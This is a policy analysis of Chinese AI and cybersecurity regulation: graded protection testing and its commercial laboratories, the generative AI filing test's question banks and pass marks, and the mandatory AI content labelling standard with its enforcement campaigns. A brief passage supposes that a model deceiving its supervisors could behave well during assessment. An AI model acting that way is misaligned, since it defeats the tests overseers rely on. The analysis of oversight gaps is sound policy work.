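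Testers interview staff, inspect settings and probe the defences with software tools. The China Information Association's *政务云平台大规模云租户网络安全等级保护测评实施指南* (2025), a guide for government systems that share a cloud platform, lists many of the level 3 checks. The network needs enough capacity for its busiest hours. Its boundary should block all traffic that the rules do not explicitly allow, and administrators should delete rules they no longer need. When the system detects an attack, it should record its source, type, target and time.

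Most of these checks have fairly clear answers, so two competent laboratories should usually agree on the results, but they are much less likely to agree on tests for severe AI risks.

The guide also allows laboratories to check some features of a shared cloud platform once and reuse the results for every department on it. Each department's own applications still need separate tests. AI regulators may want a similar shortcut for services that companies build on one model, but it would be riskier because those companies can weaken the model's safeguards when they retrain it.

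After the first round of testing, the laboratory gives the company a list of faults and suggested repairs. The company fixes the high-risk ones, the laboratory tests again, and the company files the final report with the police. The 2007 measures contain no pass mark. They require a company whose system falls short to draw up a plan and fix the system, but they do not require it to take the system offline in the meantime. At level 3, the company goes through another test within a year.

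### Laboratories as enforcers

Commercial laboratories therefore do much of the detailed checking. Northern Laboratory (北方实验, 2026), a testing company in Shenyang that has applied to list its shares on the Beijing Stock Exchange, reported the following numbers of tests and average prices in its answers to the exchange.

| Period | Level 2 reports | Average price (yuan) | Level 3 reports | Average price (yuan) |
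|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 435 | 54,900 | 801 | 62,600 |
| 2023 | 600 | 50,300 | 1,171 | 57,800 |
| 2024 | 604 | 44,200 | 1,395 | 55,700 |
| January to June 2025 | 201 | 41,000 | 524 | 44,900 |

The average price of a level 3 test fell by 28 percent over the period. The company attributes falling prices to differences between projects, larger contracts and more efficient methods. Its gross margin on security services rose from 67 percent in 2022 to 73 percent in 2024, so its costs fell faster than its prices. Better software or shallower tests could explain that, and the accounts do not show which, but a customer that only wants a report to file has little reason to pay for a deeper test.

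Most of the company's income comes from government bodies, public institutions and state-owned companies. They generally start approving budgets and running tenders in the first half of the year, and most of the testing takes place in the second half. The timing of the tests seems to depend more on the budget calendar than on any change in the threat.

The exchange also asked whether the company was secretly subcontracting its tests. The rules for laboratories forbid this, and in serious cases the authorities can suspend an offender's testing business while it corrects the violation. In 2024 Northern Laboratory paid outside firms to help with 45 of its 737 graded protection projects. Most of its contractors had no testing licence. The contractors drew up network diagrams and inventories of customers' equipment. On one contract, for China Unicom in Liaoning province, the contractor accounted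 for 75 percent of the cost.

The company described this as auxiliary work and normal industry practice, and its lawyers and the sponsor of its share listing agreed that it broke no rules. Still, the inventory affects what the testers look at, and they could easily miss a server that is not on it.

Customers may also want advice from the laboratory that tests their systems. Nantong's city governance command centre (南通市市域社会治理现代化指挥中心) invited bids to test five level 3 systems, including one that monitors hazardous chemicals, and to advise on repairs. A laboratory that does both may later have to judge whether its own advice worked.

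AI testing could easily develop the same way. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, and regulators mainly check that a report exists, evaluators will compete on price and convenience. The danger is greater for severe risks, because a weak test of whether a model can help with weapons is harder to spot than a missing firewall rule.

### Fines and the Shanghai leak

Fines under the 2017 law were small. An ordinary company faced 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if it refused to correct a problem or the problem had caused harm. In July 2017, police in Shantou, Guangdong, announced that they had warned a technology company for skipping yearly tests of a level 3 system it had registered in 2015. In Yibin, Sichuan, police fined a teacher-training centre 10,000 yuan and its head 5,000 yuan after hackers broke into the centre's website, which it had never graded, registered or tested.

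The centre's fine was less than a fifth of what Northern Laboratory charged for an average level 3 test in 2024. A company that weighed only the fine against the fee would skip the test. State bodies have a stronger reason to comply. Unlike private AI developers, they answer to superior departments, and the police can report them to those departments and recommend punishment for the officials responsible.

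A system can also suffer a serious breach despite the scheme. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller asked 10 bitcoin for what they described as the records of a billion people, copied from a Shanghai police database. Journalists phoned people listed in a sample, and some confirmed their details. Security researchers reported that a dashboard for managing the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.

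A police database of that size would almost certainly belong at level 3 or above under the 2007 criteria and need yearly tests. The authorities did not publish its grade or any test report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the police skipped the tests or passed them while the dashboard was open. The leak is therefore only suggestive evidence about how well graded protection works.

The way graded protection is run points to a conflict of interest. The Ministry of Public Security enforces the scheme and its institute certifies the testing laboratories, while police forces run some of the country's most sensitive systems. In 2023 Northern Laboratory earned 2.6 million yuan from testing the systems of a single police bureau in Liaoning. The Shanghai police later helped draft the China Information Association's guide for cloud systems.

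### The personal information specification

The 2017 Cybersecurity Law had only short rules on personal data. A company needed a lawful and necessary purpose, and it had to tell users what it was collecting and get their consent. TC260's specification, GB/T 35273, added detail. It defined sensitive data, such as health records and fingerprints, distinguished an app's core functions from its additional ones, and included a model privacy policy. The voluntary standard came out in December 2017 and took effect on 1 May 2018.

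The CAC used the specification, a voluntary standard, before it took effect. In January 2018, the payment service Alipay offered users a summary of their spending over the past year, with a small pre-ticked box agreeing to the terms of an affiliated credit-scoring service. The CAC summoned the companies and told them that they had violated the spirit of the new specification.

On 25 January 2019 the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR announced a year-long campaign against apps that collected personal data illegally. TC260, which had written the specification, helped run the working group that assessed the apps, alongside a consumer association and two industry bodies. In March the group published a guide to help developers check their own apps, and much of its detail followed the specification.

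In November the four regulators drew up their own list of violations, such as having no privacy policy or collecting data before the user agreed. Officials could now enforce many of the same expectations without relying on a voluntary standard.

Late in 2019 the police announced that they had acted against 100 apps, ordering the developers of 27 to correct problems, giving warnings over 63 and imposing fines over 10. They also opened criminal investigations into two. In December MIIT publicly named 41 apps whose developers had not fixed problems, including Tencent's messaging service QQ. In January 2020 the ministry had three apps removed from app stores. For a company that depends on its app, removal is much worse than the fines regulators could impose at the time.

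The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021 and made several of the specification's ideas binding. For example, companies must give sensitive data extra protection and assess the likely impact before processing it. More detailed advice remained in the specification, which is still voluntary. The law also allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this and two other laws.

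The specification began as a voluntary standard, and parts of it became law in less than four years. AI regulators could follow the same path by publishing a standard, citing it in warnings, running an enforcement campaign and then legislating once they know which requirements work. But apps were unusually easy to police. An inspector can install one on a phone and watch what data it sends, and a store can quickly stop distributing it. An AI model is harder to test, and nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

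### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The highest fine for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks, rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. Fang Yu (方禹) also points out in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the amendment added large data leaks as a violation with specified penalties.

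Enforcement against ordinary companies became easier too. Regulators can now fine a company 10,000 to 50,000 yuan as soon as they find that it has neglected its security duties, without waiting for it to refuse a correction or for harm to occur. If either happens, the maximum rises to 500,000 yuan, or to 2 million if the neglect leads to a large data leak. Even the lowest fines can now approach the price of a level 3 test, although 2 million yuan is still a small sum for a large AI developer.

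The amendment also added Article 20, which says the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The state will also encourage the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, concluded in its newsletter AI Safety in China that Article 20 creates no binding obligation for developers. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do, and it does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Concordia AI interpreted it as a policy signal and as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

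Article 20 could still become important, because it gives regulators a statute to cite when they write detailed rules on AI risk assessment. Graded protection also began as a brief requirement in a 1994 regulation, long before there was a working procedure.

For now, the law's older duties affect developers more. A company that serves a model over the internet is a network operator, so it has to grade and protect its systems. Article 23 requires it to prevent the theft of network data, which plausibly includes a model's trained parameters. This matters for frontier risk because thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards. But GB/T 22239 deals with computer system security, so a company could meet all its requirements while running a model that readily helped users plan an attack.

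TC260 has also started to adapt cybersecurity procedures to AI incidents. In September 2025 it released a practice guide on emergency response, which sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Under the guide, providers should set up response teams, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. According to AI Safety in China, the guide closely follows existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. The guide covers forbidden content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, but mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and leaves out loss of control.

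## Generative AI filing and its security test

GB/T 45654, the standard for the security assessment in a CAC filing, describes how many questions a developer should ask its model, which answers count as bad and how many bad answers are acceptable. Most of the test concerns content security.

### From the 2023 measures to the national standard

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 bans outputs such as incitement to subvert the state and discrimination by age or profession, and requires providers to respect copyright, privacy and other people's health. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the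 capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but regulators seem to read it broadly, since more than a thousand services have filed.

The measures contain no sample sizes or pass marks. TC260 supplied them in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, and told providers to use the document's assessment method when filing and to submit the resulting report. SESEC described the document as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, lists support for filing, registration and testing among its purposes.

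Companies that have to pass the test helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and iFlytek are among the drafters of both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the second.

The national standard outranks the technical document, TC260-003, but makes less of the test a formal requirement. The standard's main text includes a 90 percent pass mark for the model's answers. The pass marks for training data and refusals, and the minimum sizes of the question banks, are in an annex marked "for reference". TC260-003 had all of these in its main text, although it only recommended most of the minimum sizes. In practice the difference may not matter much, because the CAC decides which filings to accept.

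### Which services must file

The measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank that runs a chatbot only for its staff does not have to file. A developer also does not have to file for a powerful model it trains and uses in-house for research, even though thieves could steal the model, or the developer could lose control of it, before any public launch.

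A developer may also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Article 22 counts this as providing a service. It is less clear whether a developer that sells only to other businesses is serving "the public".

A developer files its service with the national CAC, while a company whose app only calls a filed model registers the app with the local cyberspace office. Both procedures start at the local office. Once the app is running, it must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number, so users and inspectors can check whether it went through the process.

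Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) for download appears to fall outside the filing duty because the Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention weights. The measures do not state an exemption, however, so regulators could read them differently. Anyone who downloads the weights and uses them to run a public chatbot becomes a provider and has to file.

TC260-003 closed part of this gap by requiring providers that built on another company's model to choose a filed one. The 2025 standard has no such rule, but companies still have a reason to choose a filed model, because only apps that call one can use the local registration.

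### One chatbot through the test

Suppose a developer has a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. The numbers below come from CSET's translation of the 2025 standard.

Before collecting training data from a website or supplier, the developer checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, with the same limit. Then it filters all the data using keywords, human spot checks and classifiers (AI models that sort content into categories). For the assessment, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and software checks at least a tenth of the data. The pass mark is higher for the software check, probably because software misses problems that a person would notice.

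The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and criminal risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 7,500.

Next, the developer writes three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions that test the model's answers for all 31 risks in the standard;
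- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse; and
- at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

Because of the third bank, a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. According to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the CAC also limited refusals during its tests.

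The developer then draws questions from each bank at random. If it uses the smallest samples allowed, the pass marks work out as follows.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | 2% of items checked |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
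| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

These pass marks are the same as in 2024, except that TC260-003 required separate keyword and classifier tests of answers, which the 2025 standard treats as one software check.

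The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's raw output. Many chatbots have a filter that catches bad answers before the user sees them, but a developer can't use one to pass this part of the test and has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers.

The pass marks cover all risks together, so a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The developer needs at least 50 test questions about promoting terrorism. If it writes exactly 50 for a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could give a bad answer to all 25 and still use only a quarter of the bad answers it is allowed. The refusal test has the same weakness. Its bank of 500 needs only 20 questions about terrorism, which means about 12 in a sample of 300, and the model may answer 15 questions it should refuse.

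Developers can also train a model on the questions used to test it. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, training the model on it and then testing again, but it does not require developers to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned the answers to questions it was trained on.

The developer also does not need an outside examiner. Under TC260-003, it could test the model itself or hire an assessor. If it tested the model itself, the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the legal review had to sign the report, which made particular people answerable for the results. The 2025 standard does not mention these signatures. TC260-003 also let a company report that it met the requirements only "partially", as long as it explained why and what it would do next.

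In practice the CAC has asked for much more than the minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, according to an excerpt in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The first range is 10 to 35 times the published minimum. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the process, and the numbers may have changed since, but a developer that prepared only the published minimum could have far too few questions.

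### The 31 risks

Both versions sort the risks into five groups. The table shows the minimum number of keywords and questions the 2025 standard requires for each group. Developers can choose the rest of each list.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords | Test questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
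| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | None | 100 | None |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | None | 140 | None |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 40 | None |
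| Total | 31 | | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |

The first group is content security in the narrow sense. It has about a quarter of the risks but gets 64 percent of the reserved keywords and 47 percent of the reserved refusal questions. The actual tests may be more political than this, because that 47 percent also covers terrorism and pornography, while the Wall Street Journal reported that about half of the refusal questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

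The list covers political risks as well as some that matter to users in any country, such as failing to protect private data and inventing medical advice. But all 31 risks concern the training data or the answers, rather than what a model can do, and the list does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to health, but the standard does not require one.

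The thresholds in GB/T 45654 measure how often a model produces unacceptable content. A more capable model would not face a stricter test, and it might pass more easily because it would be better at telling which questions to refuse. This largely settles the disagreement against *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which suggested that the thresholds are a form of "capability-based" safety standard.

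### The long-term risks that TC260 dropped

TC260-003 mentioned frontier risks in its general provisions. In CSET's translation, these told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

Developers could ignore the passage without failing the assessment, because it was in chapter 4 and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. TC260 attached no test questions or pass marks to the passage, and companies did not have to report what they had done about it.

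The 2025 standard leaves out the passage. TC260 may have thought that a national standard should contain only requirements that an assessor can check, or that such risks belonged in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Neither explanation suggests the committee had stopped worrying about these risks. But the standard that developers use for filing now gives them no reason to test for deception, self-replication or help with weapons.

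TC260 also dropped a duty to assess the supply of chips and software, which CSET had singled out in 2024 as a notable addition. It loosened the rule on users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Under TC260-003, providers had to take measures such as suspending service when someone did so three times in a row or five times in a day, but they now set their own limits. TC260 added requirements as well. Developers must now check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a phone or another device now need a keyword filter on the device, stored safety logs and a way to receive updates.

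### Filings, delays and penalties

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations have grown faster recently. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 598 at the end of June, and the total reached 955 four months later.

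In September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, or more than two a day. A long, independent examination of each model would be hard at that pace, although local offices may do much of the work. The CAC's announcement gives no figures for refusals or waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants fail.

Apple had one of the longest waits. Its AI features stayed out of China for nearly two years (ChannelNews, *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*). In March 2026 a software fault briefly let some Chinese users switch them on. Apple fixed it and said the service was still waiting for approval (Ma, 2026, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*). On 15 July the CAC published its first list of filed phone services, which included services from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers (Caixin, 2026, *China Clears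 Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence*).

The July filing covered only phones. Apple completed the procedure for its tablets and laptops in November, according to Jiemian News' *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). Apple is probably not typical, because it also depended on Chinese suppliers, Alibaba and Baidu, for the technology. But its experience shows that the CAC can keep even a very large company's product off the market until the filing is complete.

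The filings are concentrated in a few places. Shanghai had registered 211 apps by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). That was about a third of the national total at the end of June. Guangdong, home to Tencent and Huawei, had 47 in April. The difference could come from local industry or from how local offices interpret the rules.

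Local governments also have a reason to help companies complete the filing. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models as an economic achievement. Officials in a city that competes on this number may be reluctant to review models more strictly than other cities do.

Companies can also hire firms to guide them through the tests. The press report on refusal limits in Language Log relied on staff at such firms, and both versions of the standard provide for outside assessors. These firms face the same conflict of interest as the laboratories in graded protection. They could also sell one question bank to many developers, which would save small companies a lot of work but make the test even easier to study for.

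Companies that skip the process usually seem to face mild penalties. In September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, carried by Xinhua, two of which involved AI services without the required assessment. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several models through their APIs. The local office warned it and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan had a chat and image app inside WeChat that also lacked the required labels on AI content, and officials ordered it to take the app offline. The notice mentions no fine in either case, although several companies in the other eight cases were fined for data leaks and similar failures.

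The law partly explains this. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own, so under Article 21 regulators apply other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those do not cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service only if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

Regulators also run campaigns that target many AI products at once. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 products by July 2026. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Some of the 14,000 probably had labelling or privacy problems and did not need to file, but the number still suggests that a large part of the market operates outside the filing system until it is detected.

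### Whether the filing could carry frontier tests

Filing gives the government much of what it would need to test for severe risks. Developers must already submit an assessment before launch, and they employ people who write difficult questions and train models to refuse them. Article 19 requires them to explain their models, algorithms and training data to inspectors and to provide technical help. TC260 could revise the standard without a new law, for example by adding help with weapons as a 32nd risk and requiring a few hundred questions about it. Most developers could comply cheaply, much as phone makers did when they added WAPI.

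The current pass marks would be too lenient for such questions, though. If a model answers 5 percent of forbidden requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a request has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. That may be tolerable for an offensive joke, but an attacker might need only one set of working instructions for a pathogen.

A list of questions also can't measure how dangerous a model is when it does not refuse. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it tools, a realistic target and time. Loss of control is even harder to test, because a model that deceives its supervisors might also behave well during the assessment. Most applicants, and probably most local cyberspace offices, lack the specialists this work needs.

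Another obstacle is that a developer files when it is ready to serve the public, which may be months after it began using the model internally. The standard requires only another in-house assessment after an important upgrade. To catch severe risks early, regulators would need a check during training or before internal use, but Article 2 currently exempts both stages.

Critics see the existing test mainly as a censorship exam. Woo (2025) described it in *China is worried AI threatens party rule—and is trying to tame it* as part of an effort to stop AI from weakening the Communist Party's hold on power. CSET took a similar view of the generative AI standards as a group in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

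The models do seem to learn the political part of the test. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with the same sensitive questions, in Chinese and from accounts set to New York. All three followed the government's positions on the political system and territorial claims. This is what one would expect from a filing test that examines raw output and reserves so many questions for politics, but it does not prove that the test caused the behaviour, since the companies also had to obey older censorship rules.

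Some of the skills developers use to meet the filing requirements also apply to frontier safety. A developer that can remove political material from its training data can use similar methods to remove instructions for making a virus. Refusal training also works in much the same way for both subjects. But a team that has to maintain tens of thousands of questions, many of them political, has less time for tests that nobody requires. A good test result could also give managers the impression that they have dealt with safety.

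The critics are right about the test as it stands, but the filing procedure could still be useful. TC260 could add refusal questions about weapons fairly easily. Serious tests of hacking ability or loss of control would be much harder to add, and regulators could not run them on two new services a day, so they would have to select the few most capable models. The measures allow this, because Article 16 requires regulators to write rules for different types and grades of service.

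## The mandatory labelling standard

GB 45438-2025 specifies how AI services must label the text, images, audio and video they generate for the public. Unlike the standard behind the filing test, it is mandatory. It took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside measures from the CAC and three other agencies. Those measures set out who must add labels, check them and declare AI content. Neither document addresses frontier risk, but they are an example of AI requirements that China has made binding.

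### What a label consists of

The standard requires two kinds of label, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the detailed rules for the first kind.

| Content | Visible or audible label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI" | Start, middle or end | Clear font and colour |
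| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short (Morse code for "AI") | Start, middle or end | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side, for 2 seconds |

In a phone video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high. A chatbot can display a permanent notice on the screen instead.

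The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture or video, in a field whose name includes "AIGC". The field holds a code showing whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, the name of the service that made it, and a unique number. It also has matching entries for the platform that distributes the file, and a spare entry where the service can store data for detecting tampering.

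The standard allows but does not require digital watermarks, which alter the pixels or sound directly. Metadata is easier to add and read than a watermark, but also much easier to remove.

Visible labels are required only where the public is likely to be confused, as SESEC pointed out when the drafts appeared. In practice, the requirement covers most consumer AI. The standard's typical cases include chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and text-to-image generation.

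### Who has to do what

The measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English, divide the work of labelling between several parties. For a short video made with an AI service and posted on social media, these are the AI service, the person who posts the video and the platform.

The AI service adds both labels and keeps the visible one in downloaded files. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may provide one if its terms make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep a log for at least six months. This exception does not mention metadata, so the hidden label should stay.

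The user has to declare the video as AI-generated when posting it. The platform also checks the metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user has declared the video, it says the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, the platform has to look for other traces of AI and mark the video as suspected AI-generated content if it finds any. The measures set no minimum for how many undeclared videos the platform should catch.

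Before listing an app, an app store must ask the developer whether the app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labelling materials. The measures also ban anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels, or from supplying tools for doing so.

The standard has a gap for open-weight models, as the filing rules do. When someone runs a downloaded video model on their own computer, the standard doesn't require the software to add a label. The user must still declare that the video is AI-generated when posting it. If they don't, the platform has to detect it without a label or declaration.

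### From draft to mandatory standard

The basic duty to label AI-generated content predates these rules. Huanqiu's *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025), an expert commentary, describes the labelling rules as a more detailed version of principles in China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", an earlier regulatory term for AI-generated media.

The CAC released the draft measures and the draft standard on 14 September 2024, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*. Comments on the measures closed after a month. TC260 took comments on the standard until 13 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard*. SAMR and the SAC issued the standard on 28 February 2025. A week later the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator signed the measures, which they published on 14 March as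 *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025).

The standard took five and a half months to go from public draft to issue. GB/T 45654 took eleven months, although it was only a recommended standard.

One reason for the speed was probably that the CAC wanted the standard. According to the foreword, the CAC, under its party name, proposed the standard and manages it. It also led the work on the measures and inspects companies for compliance. It tied labelling to procedures it already ran by requiring companies to submit labelling materials when they file an algorithm or a security assessment.

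Some companies wanted the detail too. Geopolitechs wrote that regulators were responding to industry frustration over vague rules, and that a mandatory standard can matter more to compliance staff than the law.

Above all, the requirement was technically simple. A service can comply at little expense by printing a few words and writing a short string into a file. An inspector can check for the label by downloading the file, without access to the model or help from the developer, and two inspectors should nearly always agree on whether it is there.

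TC260 put the remaining details in practice guides. On 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, it adopted a guide on where to put the hidden label in JPEG, PNG and other image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. 李 (2025), a researcher at CAICT, counted seven guides in all and still thought the system would need to be rolled out gradually.

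### Campaigns and penalties

*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that regulators disclosed no major enforcement action until February 2026. Several large totals followed, but they measure different things.

| Announced | What the total covers | Content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 items | 13,421 |
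| May 2026 | Short-video labels of every kind, since January | 520,000 videos | 68,000 |
| July 2026 | Short-video labels of every kind, since May | 241,000 videos | 21,000 |
| September 2026 | AI misuse of every kind, second phase of a campaign | 5.61 million items | 49,000 |

Only the February figures, which TechNode (2026) reported, specifically cover unlabelled AI content, and even those include impersonation and invented news. The May total comes from Yicai Global (2026) and the July total from The Beijing News' *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). Many of the July cases were staged family dramas unrelated to AI. The September total comes from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Poor labelling was one of that campaign's 14 targets, according to 千龙网's *2026年度抖音网络法治热词发布* (2026).

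In May 2026 the CAC also required short-video platforms to make every user choose one of six tags before posting, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed". CCTV News tested 12 platforms in early June and found that ten enforced the choice, while JD and Baidu's publishing platform let reporters post without it (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). From 14 June platforms were to refuse AI videos without a proper label, according to *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a state-media commentary. The mandatory choice makes the label harder to forget, but someone who wants to deceive viewers can still choose "no label needed".

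Large companies have received much milder treatment than individual accounts. In April 2026 the CAC announced action over three products from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng. According to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and had responsible staff punished. Jiang mentions no fine.

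A Sichuan company fared worse and had to take its WeChat app offline. *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that the app lacked visible labels, hidden labels and labels on exported files. But it had also skipped its security assessment, so the missing labels alone might not have forced it offline.

Like the Interim Measures on generative AI, the labelling measures leave penalties to other laws. In the ByteDance case, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and its own rules on generative AI and labelling. So far, making the standard mandatory has clarified what companies must build more than it has increased the penalties for noncompliance.

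### Missing and stripped labels

Official statistics count the labels that companies add. In September 2026 Beijing's cyberspace regulator reported 597 billion items labelled when AI services generated them and more than 800 million labelled during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). People never post most of what chatbots write for them, so the gap between these figures does not mean that platforms missed almost everything. The figures also don't show what share of posted AI content goes unlabelled, because they don't include the total amount posted.

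*AI痕迹追踪简史*, by 林, describes two tests by journalists in autumn 2025 that show weak points in the platforms' labelling. In the first week of the rules, Douyin's automatic detection barely worked, while Kuaishou's did reasonably well. In the second test, in late October, Douyin had the best detection rate, while Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video service labelled none of the AI videos that lacked a watermark.

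By June 2026 the platforms were better at catching AI-generated images whose labels were intact. 尹 (2026) reported in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* that they flagged AI-generated pictures of jewellery within ten minutes, but missed the same pictures after reporters ran them through label-removal tools, many of which sell for 1 to 10 yuan. Experts told the reporters that platforms mostly rely on quick checks such as reading metadata, because examining every upload closely would be expensive and slow. The experts also thought stronger watermarks and the standard's anti-tampering entry could withstand such tools, so part of the problem is that the rules leave these protections optional.

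Labels seem to help investigators. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that tracing responsibility in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news took 12 hours, compared with an average of 72, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). This is only one case, and a careful fraudster would have removed the metadata first.

Videos that are correctly labelled as AI-generated may still mislead viewers. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (张, 2026) describes AI-generated videos of a poor boy called "Xiaohai" who tearfully tells viewers about his life. Older viewers bought goods to help him, and some took trains to visit him. The accounts had labelled the videos as the measures require, but the text was small and some viewers did not notice or understand it.

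### What a mandatory frontier standard would need

Labelling had an observable requirement, an agreed test and a regulator that wanted a standard. For frontier risk, the requirements are currently much less observable, there is much less agreement on how to test them, and it is unclear how much regulators want a standard.

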